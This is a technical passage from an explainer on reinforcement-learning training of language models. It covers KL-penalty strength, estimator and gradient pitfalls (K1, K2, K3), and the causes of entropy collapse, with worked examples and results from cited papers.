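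The effect is easy to calculate when a checker gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0. If the reference answers a question correctly with probability p, the target's accuracy is

p · exp(1/β) / (p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

| Reference's accuracy | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.3 | Target at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 76% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 22% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 2.7% | 96% |
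| 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.003% | 2.2% |

At β = 0.1, the target is nearly always right even if the reference is right only once in a thousand tries. But the model must produce a correct response before it can learn from one. If it samples 16 responses, the chance that at least one is correct is 1.6% at a success rate of 0.1%, compared with 81% at a success rate of 10%. Removing the penalty doesn't improve these odds at the start of training, because the model still begins as a copy of the reference. With a small β, the starting point can therefore limit learning more than the penalty does.

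A good reference policy can solve the exploration problem that the entropy bonus could not. In the 20-step chain, an agent that follows a reference policy with a 0.9 probability of moving forward at each step reaches the end 12% of the time, while an agent that acts at random reaches it about once in a million tries. If the reference moves forward with probability 0.1, the chance is one in 10^20, so staying close to the reference is worse than acting at random.

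Some evidence suggests that trained models can achieve more than their starting models do in practice. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares them by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If training only made the starting model's existing solutions more frequent, the starting model should catch up as k grows. In these multi-turn tasks, the trained models stayed ahead with GRPO, PPO and a third algorithm. One possible explanation is that small improvements at each step multiply over a long task. The comparison does not isolate the effect of a KL penalty, and no finite number of attempts can show that the starting model would never have succeeded.

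### Both sides of the penalty in a planning problem

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, studied the trade-off in a setting simple enough for proofs. A model has to find a path through a network of nodes, given a start and a destination, and gets a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. Their Theorem 4.4 describes where training with a KL penalty can settle. For each possible next node k, either the model never chooses it or

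q(k) ∝ q_base(k) · exp(p(k)/β)

Here q(k) is the trained model's probability of choosing k, q_base(k) is the starting model's, and p(k) is the chance that the path ends up valid if the model chooses k.

Suppose two next nodes both always lead to the destination, and the starting model chooses one three times as often as the other. Their exponential factors are equal, so the trained model keeps the three-to-one ratio. The paper also proves that without the penalty, once the model has stopped making mistakes, its choices among valid nodes never become more even on average. In practice, those choices kept narrowing.

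Suppose that only one next node is valid and the starting model chooses it 1% of the time. At β = 0.3, the trained model chooses it at most 22% of the time, as in the table above. The limit is lower if the model often goes wrong later in the path, because p(k) is then below 1. The KL penalty that keeps a rare valid choice from disappearing therefore also limits how common it can become.

Wang and colleagues tested the KL penalty on a very small transformer trained to find paths through a network of 100 nodes. Without the penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training problems, but the number of different correct paths it found in 100 samples fell to one per problem. As that number approached one, further training also made the model worse on new problems. A stronger penalty preserved more paths and prevented some of the overfitting, but it lowered training accuracy and limited how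 much the model could improve on new problems.

The theorem assumes that the model's next choice depends only on the current node and the destination. The attention patterns in the small transformer supported this assumption, but when a language model writes a long argument, its next choice depends on far more information. The practical lesson, that the quality of the starting model limits how much the penalty helps, needs evidence from larger models and more varied tasks.

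### A sweep of the penalty weight

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, provide some. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on problems that have several correct solutions, and tried six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3. A program checked whether each response was correct and which solution it used. Their measure of diversity is

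1 − Σ q_c²

where q_c is the share of correct responses that use solution c. This is the probability that two randomly chosen correct responses use different solutions. It is 0 if the model always uses the same one and 1 − 1/m if it uses m solutions equally often. Because it counts only correct responses, a model cannot raise its score by making more varied mistakes.

Two tasks gave opposite results. In PantryPlan, the model picks ingredients to meet nutritional targets, and the average problem has about 18 known solutions. In MathIR, it picks a sequence of algebraic operations to solve an equation. The table compares the strongest penalty with no penalty and with replay, which stores one example of each correct solution the model finds and keeps training on all of them equally.

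| Task | Method | pass@8 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | No penalty | 0.531 | 0.000 |
| PantryPlan | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.825 | 0.931 |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.797 | 0.557 |
| MathIR | No penalty | 0.460 | 0.000 |
| MathIR | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.207 | 0.099 |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.816 | 0.039 |

In PantryPlan, the penalty did better than replay on both measures. A model that used about 14 solutions equally often would score a diversity of 0.931, while one that used about two equally often would score 0.557. The starting model's diversity was 0.91, so there was diversity for the penalty to preserve.

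In MathIR, the penalty more than halved the success rate. It raised diversity from 0.039 to 0.099, but at both values nearly all correct responses use the same solution. The starting model was probably a poor model to stay close to, since even an untrained model with 7 billion parameters solved only 22.7% of the MathIR problems in eight attempts.

The pass@8 figures without a penalty average only two training runs, so small differences mean little, but these gaps are large. On a graph-colouring task, d'Aliberti and colleagues also found that replay gave a better combination of accuracy and diversity than any β they tested. They conclude that a penalty can preserve only the diversity the reference already has, whereas replay depends on what the model discovers during training. No single β at the strong end of the range suited both PantryPlan and MathIR, which is a problem when training one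 model on many tasks.

### Does the penalty reduce the number of samples needed?

Theorists have studied the penalty in contextual bandits, one-step problems where the learner sees a prompt, chooses a response and observes a noisy reward. Without a penalty, coming within ε of the best possible reward takes a number of samples of order 1/ε². The 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues proved that with a penalty and a small enough ε, the order is

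1/(βε)

and that no algorithm can improve on this in general. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the two expressions give 1,000 and 10,000, leaving out constants. The penalty helps only when ε is smaller than β.

The saving comes from how errors in the estimated reward affect the policy. Without a penalty, a tiny error can make the learner switch completely from the best response to another one, and the loss is proportional to the error. With a penalty, the same error shifts the probabilities only slightly, and the loss is at most the average squared error divided by β. After n samples, the squared error shrinks as 1/n, while the error itself shrinks only as 1/√n.

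The algorithm first samples from the reference model to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then samples from the target policy for that estimate and refines the estimate using all the data. The theorem assumes that the reference model's responses are varied enough for the learner to predict the reward of other responses too. It also assumes that the true reward belongs to a known family of functions and that the learner can compute the target policy exactly, though language-model training only approximates it.

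The same rate holds for human comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. In this setting, the number of samples needed also includes a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward.

Later work removed the assumption about the reference's coverage. Zhao and colleagues (2025) add a bonus for responses whose reward is uncertain, and prove that the total loss grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds instead of its square root. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gets a logarithmic rate without a bonus, because the penalty keeps every possible target's probabilities within a bounded factor of the reference's. Sampling from the current target therefore always leaves each response some chance of being chosen.

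This guarantee weakens quickly as β falls. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) gives a bound containing the factor exp(2/β), which is 7.4 at β = 1 and about 485 million at β = 0.1. It also finds that an exploration bonus gives better guarantees when the penalty is weak.

All of these fast rates are for loss on the regularised objective. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that an algorithm can do well on this objective without earning the most reward. In the three-action example at β = 1, the untrained reference is within 0.024 of the best regularised score but earns 0.851 less reward than the best action. Ji and colleagues also prove that the advantage of these fast rates disappears when the penalty is weak. With 10 actions and 100,000 rounds, this happens once β falls below about 0.01, up to constants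 and logarithmic factors.

The theorems therefore do not show that a KL penalty helps a language model reach high reward with less data. Zhao and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that large models improve after only tens of thousands of samples, but a capable starting model could explain this even if the penalty had no effect.

### Who still uses the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the penalty coefficient β during training to reach a chosen KL divergence. According to Lambert, their controller could change β by at most 2% per update. Most later recipes for training on human feedback use a small fixed β, and many recipes for training on checkable answers use no KL penalty.

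Lambert's lecture lists several recent examples. The GLM-5 team removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. Lambert and colleagues tried a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. Open-instruct, a public training codebase, still has a fixed β of 0.05.

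Lambert gives two reasons for the change. First, a program that checks answers is much harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so there is less need to protect against its errors. Second, agents take many steps per task, and the software that generates their responses can assign those responses slightly different probabilities than the training software does. The more urgent problem is then the gap between the policy being trained and the one that produced the data. A penalty toward the starting model does not directly address this gap, but DPPO and similar methods limit it.

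Lambert describes evidence that, even without the penalty, reinforcement learning on a model's own responses tends to find solutions close to the starting model. In one navigation experiment, researchers trained a model on one set of direction words and tested it on another. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the second set from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised training on examples cut it to 1.3%.

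Some researchers still include the penalty. *Clearing the FoG* (2026), which trains agents to search for evidence in knowledge graphs, uses β = 0.03 with the supervised starting model as the reference. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) tested training with and without a penalty and found no noticeable difference in success on the training tasks. That comparison did not measure forgetting or diversity, where the penalty might have mattered more.

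A compromise is to replace the reference with the current model from time to time. If each round of training between resets reaches its optimum, i rounds have the same target as one round with the original reference and weight β/i, as with a penalty toward the previous policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resetting the reference with shrinking β to match, in training on a learned reward. Shrinking β did better than keeping it fixed, but resetting the reference did better still. The paper's explanation is that each reset keeps the policy near responses that the reward model scored accurately in the previous round, whereas a smaller β lets it move away from them.

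## Does it matter how the KL penalty is computed?

It can matter a great deal. Nobody can compute the exact KL divergence between two language models over whole responses, so training software estimates it from samples. Two popular estimates have the same average, but depending on where they are used in the code, the penalty can work as intended, add only noise, or push the model away from the reference model.

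### Two estimates with the same average

The exact divergence, like the constant Z in the target distribution, is a sum over every possible response. Software can sum over the whole vocabulary at one position, but not for every text that could precede it. Instead, it samples a response from the policy and looks up the probability that the policy and the reference model each assign to every token in it.

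The letter r usually stands for reward, but in the standard formulas for these estimates it is a ratio: the reference's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's. The two estimates are

K1 = −log r

K3 = r − 1 − log r

K1 is the plain log-ratio. K3 comes from Schulman's (2020) blog post *Approximating KL Divergence*. Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference gives each 0.5.

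| | Token A | Token B | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.625 | 2.5 | 1 |
| K1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 |
| K3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 |

The exact divergence is also 0.193, so both estimates are unbiased. They have the same average because K3 just adds r − 1 to K1, and r averages 1 under the policy as long as the policy can produce everything the reference can. K3 is less noisy here, with a standard deviation of 0.20 against 0.55 for K1. Like the divergence itself, it is also never negative, whereas K1 is negative for token B. These are good reasons to prefer K3 for measuring a divergence, but Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that its variance can become enormous when the two models differ a lot.

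### Why the gradient can still be wrong

Training uses the gradient of the penalty, not its value. Let k(y) be the estimate from a sampled response y. Its average is Σ π(y) k(y), and a change in the policy's parameters affects both factors. The product rule gives

∇E[k] = E[∇k(y)] + E[k(y) ∇log π(y)]

The first term covers changes in the estimate for a fixed set of samples. The second covers changes in which responses the policy samples.

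If a programmer adds k to the loss, the software differentiates the formula for k but treats the samples as fixed, so it computes only the first term. If the programmer subtracts k from the reward, the software treats k as a constant and computes only the second term. The correct gradient generally needs both. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out this mistake in several open-source projects and papers.

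K1 is a special case. The reference is fixed, so ∇K1 is just ∇log π(y), and its average is

Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

because probabilities always add up to one. The second term is therefore the whole gradient. K1 in the reward is correct, while K1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero, in which the reference does not even appear.

When K3 is used in the loss, its expected gradient is the average of (1 − r)∇log π(y), which equals the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π). K3 in the loss therefore penalises the forward KL, even though it estimates the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref). K3 in the reward gives the correct gradient minus the forward-KL gradient.

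In the two-token example, the gradient of log π with respect to token A's score is 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B. When the penalty's gradient with respect to that score is positive, the penalty lowers the score, which moves the policy towards the reference.

| Estimate | Place | Calculation | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | 0.8 × 0.470 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.916) × (−0.8) | 0.222 (correct) |
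| K1 | Loss | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) | 0 |
| K3 | Reward | 0.8 × 0.095 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.584 × (−0.8) | −0.078 |
| K3 | Loss | 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−1.5) × (−0.8) | 0.300 |

Putting K3 in the reward gives a gradient with the wrong sign here. K3 is positive whether a token has become more or less likely than under the reference, and it is largest for tokens that have become much less likely. Subtracting it from the reward therefore penalises token B most, although the policy already samples B too rarely. With other probabilities the gradient can have the right sign, but its size is still wrong.

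When used as a loss, a third estimate, K2 = ½(log r)², has the right gradient but the wrong average value, the opposite of K1. It averages 0.172 in the example, which is too low. Liu and colleagues prove that its average gradient matches that of K1 in the reward, as long as the samples are fresh. In a Sudoku experiment with diffusion language models, which do not write strictly from left to right, *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found that training was stable with K2 but collapsed with K1.

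In a long response, an early token can lead to text where the policy and the reference disagree strongly. The correct gradient includes that token's effect on the later divergence. A separate loss for each token omits this effect, but subtracting the summed K1 of the whole response from its reward includes it.

### Testing the four cases

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. They used fresh samples for every update and tried values of β from 0.05 to 1.

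K1 in the loss made training unstable in both models, especially Llama, probably because of the noise the term adds. Some Qwen runs with a small β stayed stable and scored about the same as runs without a penalty, as expected from a term whose gradient averages zero. K3 in the reward was worse and led to partial or complete collapse in both models at every β. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable.

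K1 in the reward gave better models than K3 in the loss, the other stable form. The table shows its average advantage at β = 0.05, as a percentage of the K3 score. The tests outside mathematics were college physics, chemistry and biology questions.

| Model | Mathematics tests | Science tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

A relative gain of 19.1% would raise a score of 40% to about 48%. Both models improve with the correct gradient, but where the benefit is largest differs between them, so these results don't support a general claim that a correct gradient helps most on unfamiliar subjects.

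Shah and colleagues also put the same estimate in both the reward and the loss, which restores the missing term. In a shorter run with Qwen at β = 0.1, K3 in both places beat K3 in the loss alone and did best of all on the tests outside mathematics. Both setups used the same estimate, so this is evidence that the gradient matters.

The comparison at equal β is imperfect, though, because the same β can restrain a model more under one form than under the other, as the gradients of 0.222 and 0.300 in the example show. Lower values of β gave better results throughout, so differences in strength could account for part of the gap. Even with a correct gradient, the penalty may not improve results. Training without any penalty worked best on a task where Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had to predict what a piece of code would do.

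### Why K3 in the loss is stable

GRPO made it common to put K3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues suggest that this trains stably because it minimises the forward KL at each token. The intended divergence is the reverse KL, but both are zero only when the policy matches the reference, so the penalty still pulls the policy towards the reference.

Tang and Munos call this effect incidental. The term r − 1 has mean zero, so multiplying it by any number λ leaves the estimate of the reverse KL unbiased. When that estimate is used as a loss, however, its expected gradient is λ times the forward-KL gradient. Changing λ therefore changes the strength of the regularisation, and setting it to zero removes the regularisation entirely.

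Once there is a reward, the forward KL also leads to a different policy. If R(a) is the reward, the optimum in a one-step problem is

π(a) = β π_ref(a) / (c − R(a))

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. The table applies this formula to the three-action problem with rewards (1.0, 0.9, 0.1) and reference (0.01, 0.05, 0.94).

| Penalty | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
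| Reverse KL, β = 1 | 0.023 | 0.103 | 0.874 |
| Forward KL, β = 1 | 0.040 | 0.143 | 0.817 |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | 0.351 | 0.645 | 0.004 |
| Forward KL, β = 0.1 | 0.846 | 0.049 | 0.104 |

Both policies stay near the reference and resemble each other when the penalty is strong, but they favour different actions when it is weak. The forward KL only slightly penalises making a rare action common, so action 1 becomes the most likely. It heavily penalises abandoning a common action, so action 3 keeps a tenth of the probability despite being nearly worthless.

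Tang and Munos found a similar pattern. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH with β = 0.001 and compared the reward each method reached at a given divergence from the starting model. K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar results, which they attributed to the model staying close to its starting point. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, with the two policies starting far apart. The correct gradient for each token steadily reduced the reverse KL, while K3 in the loss made little progress. Gradients that also counted the effect on later tokens reduced the reverse KL even faster.

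The size of the gradient explains some of this. For each sampled token, the correct gradient multiplies ∇log π by −log r, while K3 in the loss multiplies it by 1 − r. These multipliers are nearly equal when r is close to 1. If the policy makes a token 100 times as likely as the reference does, they are 4.6 and 0.99, so K3 pushes the policy back toward the reference much more weakly. If the policy makes the token 100 times less likely, they are −4.6 and −99. With fresh samples the policy rarely draws such a token, but when it does, the update can be very large.

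### Correcting for old samples

Language-model training often generates a large batch of responses and then makes several updates from it. After the first update, the samples come from an older policy, π_old, and neither K1 nor K3 has the right average any more. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, point out that GRPO reweights the reward part of its objective for this change but not the KL part. Their correction multiplies each token's estimate by w, the ratio π/π_old that PPO clips:

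w · K3

The weight does more than correct the average. Because w contains the current policy, the software differentiates it too, which supplies the missing half of the product rule:

∇(w · K3) = w (K3 + 1 − r) ∇log π = −w log r ∇log π

This is the correct gradient for K1 in the reward, applied one token at a time. It works even with fresh samples, when w equals 1, because the derivative of w is still nonzero.

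*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) adopted this form. It found that uncorrected K3 gave huge weights to tokens that were much less likely under the current policy than under the reference, and that the resulting noise degraded the model's text over time. Suppose the old policy and the reference both gave a token a probability of 1%, and the current policy gives it 0.01%. Uncorrected K3 multiplies ∇log π by −99, while the corrected version multiplies it by −0.046.

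The correction is exact only for single tokens. The chance of reaching a given point in a response has also changed, and correcting for that requires multiplying the ratios of all the tokens so far. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that GRPO uses single-token ratios because they vary much less than the product, although this introduces some bias.

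Zhang and colleagues tested objectives with the right weights on Qwen3-4B. Their best version scored 52% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, against 41% for GRPO and 47% for DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. But they also changed the clipping and regularly reset the reference policy to the current policy, so the weights may not account for all of the gain. In both versions of their algorithm, forward KL did better on the 2024 examination and reverse KL did better on the 2025 one.

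Shah and colleagues studied old samples without this correction. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a number puzzle, in an asynchronous set-up, where the model generates responses while training continues. The policy that generated the samples could be 5, 10 or 20 updates behind. At β = 0.005, training was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but unstable with the other two forms or no penalty. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH with a lag of 10, and K1 in the reward again scored higher than K3 in the loss on every test. None of the four forms has a correct gradient for whole responses in this setting, so gradient correctness can't fully explain which ones work. Still, a penalty towards the starting model can help with stale data, if only indirectly.

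### Reading "with KL" and "without KL"

A paper that reports no difference between training with and without a KL penalty may have put K1 in the loss, in which case neither run had an effective penalty. If training with a penalty collapses, the cause may be K3 in the reward. To interpret such results, a reader needs to know which estimator was used, whether it was in the reward or the loss, the value of β and how old the samples were. The algorithm's name is not enough, because implementations differ. The original GRPO has a KL term, but according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the GRPO trainer in that widely used library sets β to zero by default. Even without a KL penalty, GRPO still restrains its updates by clipping them.

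The distinction matters especially for claims about diversity, because the forward KL penalises the policy more strongly for dropping behaviours that are common in the reference. In Shah and colleagues' Qwen models, entropy during training was lower with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss. A finding that GRPO's usual penalty preserves diversity may therefore be evidence about the forward KL, even if the paper's stated objective contains the reverse KL.

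## Why does entropy collapse when language models are trained with reinforcement learning?

Entropy collapse is a fall in policy entropy to near zero early in training, after which the model produces few new answers. The main cause is that a pretrained language model already assigns high probability to many of the answers that earn reward. Training raises their probability further, so the distribution narrows. Sample reuse, clipping and rounding errors can speed up the fall, and sampling noise can lower entropy even when every answer earns the same reward.

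### The pattern in training logs

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a language model learning to answer questions with a search tool. Its average token entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps. Training didn't crash, but the model's attempts at each question became so alike that they gave it little to learn from. In GRPO, a group of responses to one prompt produces no gradient if they all earn the same reward. If the model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, all the responses in a group of eight are correct about 6% of the time. At 99% accuracy, this happens about 92% of the time. A model that becomes nearly certain of a wrong answer also gets no gradient, so it stops improving on that question.

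Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found the same pattern in 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty toward the starting model. On average, 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, a third of the way through training, the figures were 94% and 93%.

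Average accuracy (pass@1) usually rises as entropy collapses, while pass@k may stall or fall. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and sampled 64 answers to each test question. Across five mathematics tests, average accuracy rose from 20.4% to 45.0%, but pass@64 rose only from 68.4% to 71.3%. On IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, average accuracy rose from 22.7% to 29.8% while pass@64 fell from 80.5% to 70.4%.

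Average accuracy and pass@k can move in opposite directions because pass@k depends heavily on problems the model rarely solves. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 5%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average accuracy rises from 17.5% to 45%, but average pass@64 falls from 98% to 53%.

### Why rewarding likely answers lowers entropy

Let z(a) be the score that the softmax function turns into the probability π(a). Differentiating the entropy formula gives

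∂H/∂z(a) = −π(a) · (log π(a) + H)

The policy's average log-probability is −H, so the bracket is positive for an action whose log-probability is above average and negative for one below it. Raising the score of a likely action therefore lowers entropy, and raising the score of a rare action increases it. For a small update that changes each score by Δz(a), the total effect is

ΔH ≈ −Σ π(a) · (log π(a) + H) · Δz(a) = −Cov(log π(a), Δz(a))

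The covariance is positive if the update tends to raise the scores of actions that are already likely. *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives the formula in the same way, from a first-order approximation that ignores the square and higher powers of the update.

The natural policy gradient changes each score by the learning rate η times the advantage A(a). The change in entropy is then

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log π(a), A(a))

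With the plain policy gradient, π(a)A(a) replaces A(a). The effect on entropy is usually in the same direction but smaller, because the factor π(a) reduces the changes to rare actions.

Take a policy that chooses action 1 with probability 0.8 and action 2 with probability 0.2, which has an entropy of 0.500 nats. Suppose only action 1 earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.8, so the advantages are 0.2 and −0.8, and the covariance is

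0.8 × 0.277 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−1.109) × (−0.8) = 0.222

where 0.277 and −1.109 are the two values of log π(a) + H. At η = 0.1, the formula predicts that entropy will fall by 0.022 nats with the natural gradient, and the exact calculation gives the same answer to three decimal places. With the plain gradient, the predicted fall is only 0.007.

If only action 2 earns the reward, the covariance changes sign and entropy rises by 0.022. Entropy keeps rising until both actions have a probability of 0.5, then falls towards zero as the probability of action 2 approaches 1. Punishing an action has the opposite effect to rewarding it, so punishing the likely action raises entropy and punishing the rare one lowers it.

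A pretrained model is usually in the first situation, because it is right more often when it is confident. Cui and colleagues found higher covariances on easy prompts than on hard ones. The covariance was largest early in training, then shrank but stayed positive, so entropy kept falling. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues point out in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that even an algorithm that uses fresh samples for every update will lose entropy if the starting model's confidence already matches the reward.

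### Can entropy predict accuracy?

Cui and colleagues fitted a simple curve to the relation between accuracy R and entropy H during training:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and its training data. The curve implies that accuracy has a ceiling of b − a, which it reaches when entropy is zero. If entropy falls from 0.6 nats to 0.1, for example, the model has already made 87% of the gain that the curve allows.

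Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. In Qwen2.5-7B, three algorithms that estimate advantages differently followed the same curve. The curve's constants changed smoothly with model size, so a developer could estimate a large model's ceiling from smaller models.

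Cui and colleagues describe this as the model trading entropy for reward. But a close fit does not show that accuracy can rise only if entropy falls, and they say the law may not be universal, since studies with other models or with data from other policies saw different patterns. Jin and colleagues reached similar accuracy at very different levels of entropy. In one run, they used an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below the starting model's level of 0.366. It ended with an entropy of 0.309 and an average accuracy of 45.4% on the mathematics tests, compared with 0.018 and 45.0% for a run without the bonus. This doesn't contradict the original data, because the law was fitted to runs without such interventions.

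Part of the relation may be simple bookkeeping. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split the entropy of whole responses into three parts:

H(π) = h(ρ) + ρH₊ + (1 − ρ)H₋

Here ρ is the model's accuracy on a prompt, H₊ is the entropy among its correct responses, H₋ is the entropy among its incorrect ones, and h(ρ) is the uncertainty about whether a response is correct. h(ρ) is at most 0.69 nats. In the experiments, H₋ was usually several times H₊, because a response can be wrong in many ways.

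Suppose correct responses have an entropy H₊ of 50 nats and incorrect responses have an entropy H₋ of 150 nats. If accuracy rises from 20% to 60%, total entropy falls from about 130 to 90 nats even if the correct responses stay as varied as before. This fall is harmless and roughly linear in accuracy, which may explain some of the fitted curve. It cannot explain a fall in pass@k, because pass@k rises with accuracy on each prompt, so it falls only if the model has become worse at some problems.

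### Testing the covariance formula

Cui and colleagues tested the formula by training Qwen2.5-7B with fresh samples for every update. They treated each response as one action and plotted the covariance and the fall in entropy at each step. Both were large at first and then levelled off at lower values. This similarity supports the theory, but many quantities shrink as training stabilises, so it is fairly weak evidence that one determines the other.

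Jin and colleagues used a stricter test. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in five ways and calculated the rank correlation between the covariance and the fall in entropy from step to step. The correlations were generally weak for both the plain and natural versions of the formula. Jin and colleagues suspect the optimiser is responsible. The derivation assumes that each score changes in proportion to its gradient, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step using a running record of past gradients. They did not test this explanation by switching to a simpler optimiser without this rescaling.

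Shared parameters are another possible reason. The formula assumes that every token in every context has its own score, but an update to a neural network for one token also changes the scores of others. Petrenko and colleagues give a more general version that includes this interaction:

ΔH ≈ −η · E[ A(a) · (log π(a′) + H) · u(a)·u(a′) ]

Here a and a′ are independent samples from the policy, and u(a) is the gradient of log π(a) with respect to the network's parameters. The product u(a)·u(a′) measures how much an update for one token affects the other. If it is zero for every pair of different tokens, each update affects only its own token, and the result again depends on whether likely tokens have high advantages.

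Even so, the theory seems right about the general direction. Most sampled tokens are likely ones, so rewarding samples should usually lower entropy and punishing them should raise it. In another experiment, Jin and colleagues found that the final entropy was 0.015 when they left out tokens with negative advantages and 0.884 when they left out tokens with positive advantages. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern, with 0.028 and 2.180. The covariance is therefore better for explaining which kinds of update reduce entropy than for predicting the change at any particular step.

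### Reusing samples

Under the usual clipping limits, entropy falls faster when the model is updated several times on one batch of responses. Jin and colleagues tested this by varying only the number of updates per batch.

| Updates per batch | Final entropy | Average accuracy, mathematics | pass@64, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| 2 | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |

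Making four updates from the same data left less than a sixth as much entropy as making one. Rewards on the training problems were higher, but test results barely improved and pass@64 fell. Petrenko and colleagues explain that extra updates move the policy further before the next round of sampling, which amplifies the effect of the covariance. But when Jin and colleagues changed the clipping limits so that entropy rose, more updates made it rise faster.

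Training on a narrow set of problems has a similar effect. A model that Jin and colleagues trained on 616 similar problems ended with an entropy of 0.024, compared with 0.118 for a model trained on the full set of about 17,000. Its average accuracy on the mathematics tests was slightly higher, at 45.1%, but its pass@64 was almost five points lower.

### How clipping changes entropy

PPO and GRPO usually stop rewarding a token once its probability has risen by 20%, and stop punishing it once its probability has fallen by 20%. These two limits have opposite effects on entropy.

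A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot reach the upper limit of 1.2 times its old probability, because that would be 1.08, and the same is true of any token above 0.833. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, after a small change in its score. The upper limit therefore mostly blocks rewards for less likely tokens, which are the rewards that would raise entropy.

The lower limit mostly protects rare tokens. If the other scores stay fixed, reducing a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.008 requires lowering its score by only 0.23, while reducing it from 0.95 to 0.76 requires lowering its score by 1.79. Rare tokens are therefore more likely to reach the limit, which stops training from suppressing them further and helps preserve entropy.

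DAPO raises the upper limit from 20% to 28% and leaves the lower limit at 20%. Jin and colleagues compared this with other limits, using four updates per batch:

| Range of ratios before clipping | Final entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.018 |
| 0.80 to 1.28 (DAPO) | 0.539 |
| 0.72 to 1.20 | 0.016 |
| 0.88 to 1.20 | 0.047 |
| No clipping | 0.067 |

With DAPO's limits, entropy ended above the starting model's 0.366, so a small change in the upper limit can overcorrect. Removing clipping helped much less, probably because it also removed the protection for rare tokens.

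In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of clipping by giving responses random rewards. Such rewards favour no response, so to first order they should not change entropy on average. With both clipping limits at 20%, entropy still fell in models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, because the upper limit lowered entropy more than the lower limit raised it. Other researchers had found that training on random rewards improved some Qwen models, and Park, Kim and colleagues suggest that the main effect of such training may be this loss of entropy.

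The theory depends on how uneven a language model's predictions are. In one of the models tested, a single token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. When training instead started from a randomly initialised model, whose predictions were nearly uniform, random rewards left entropy roughly constant.

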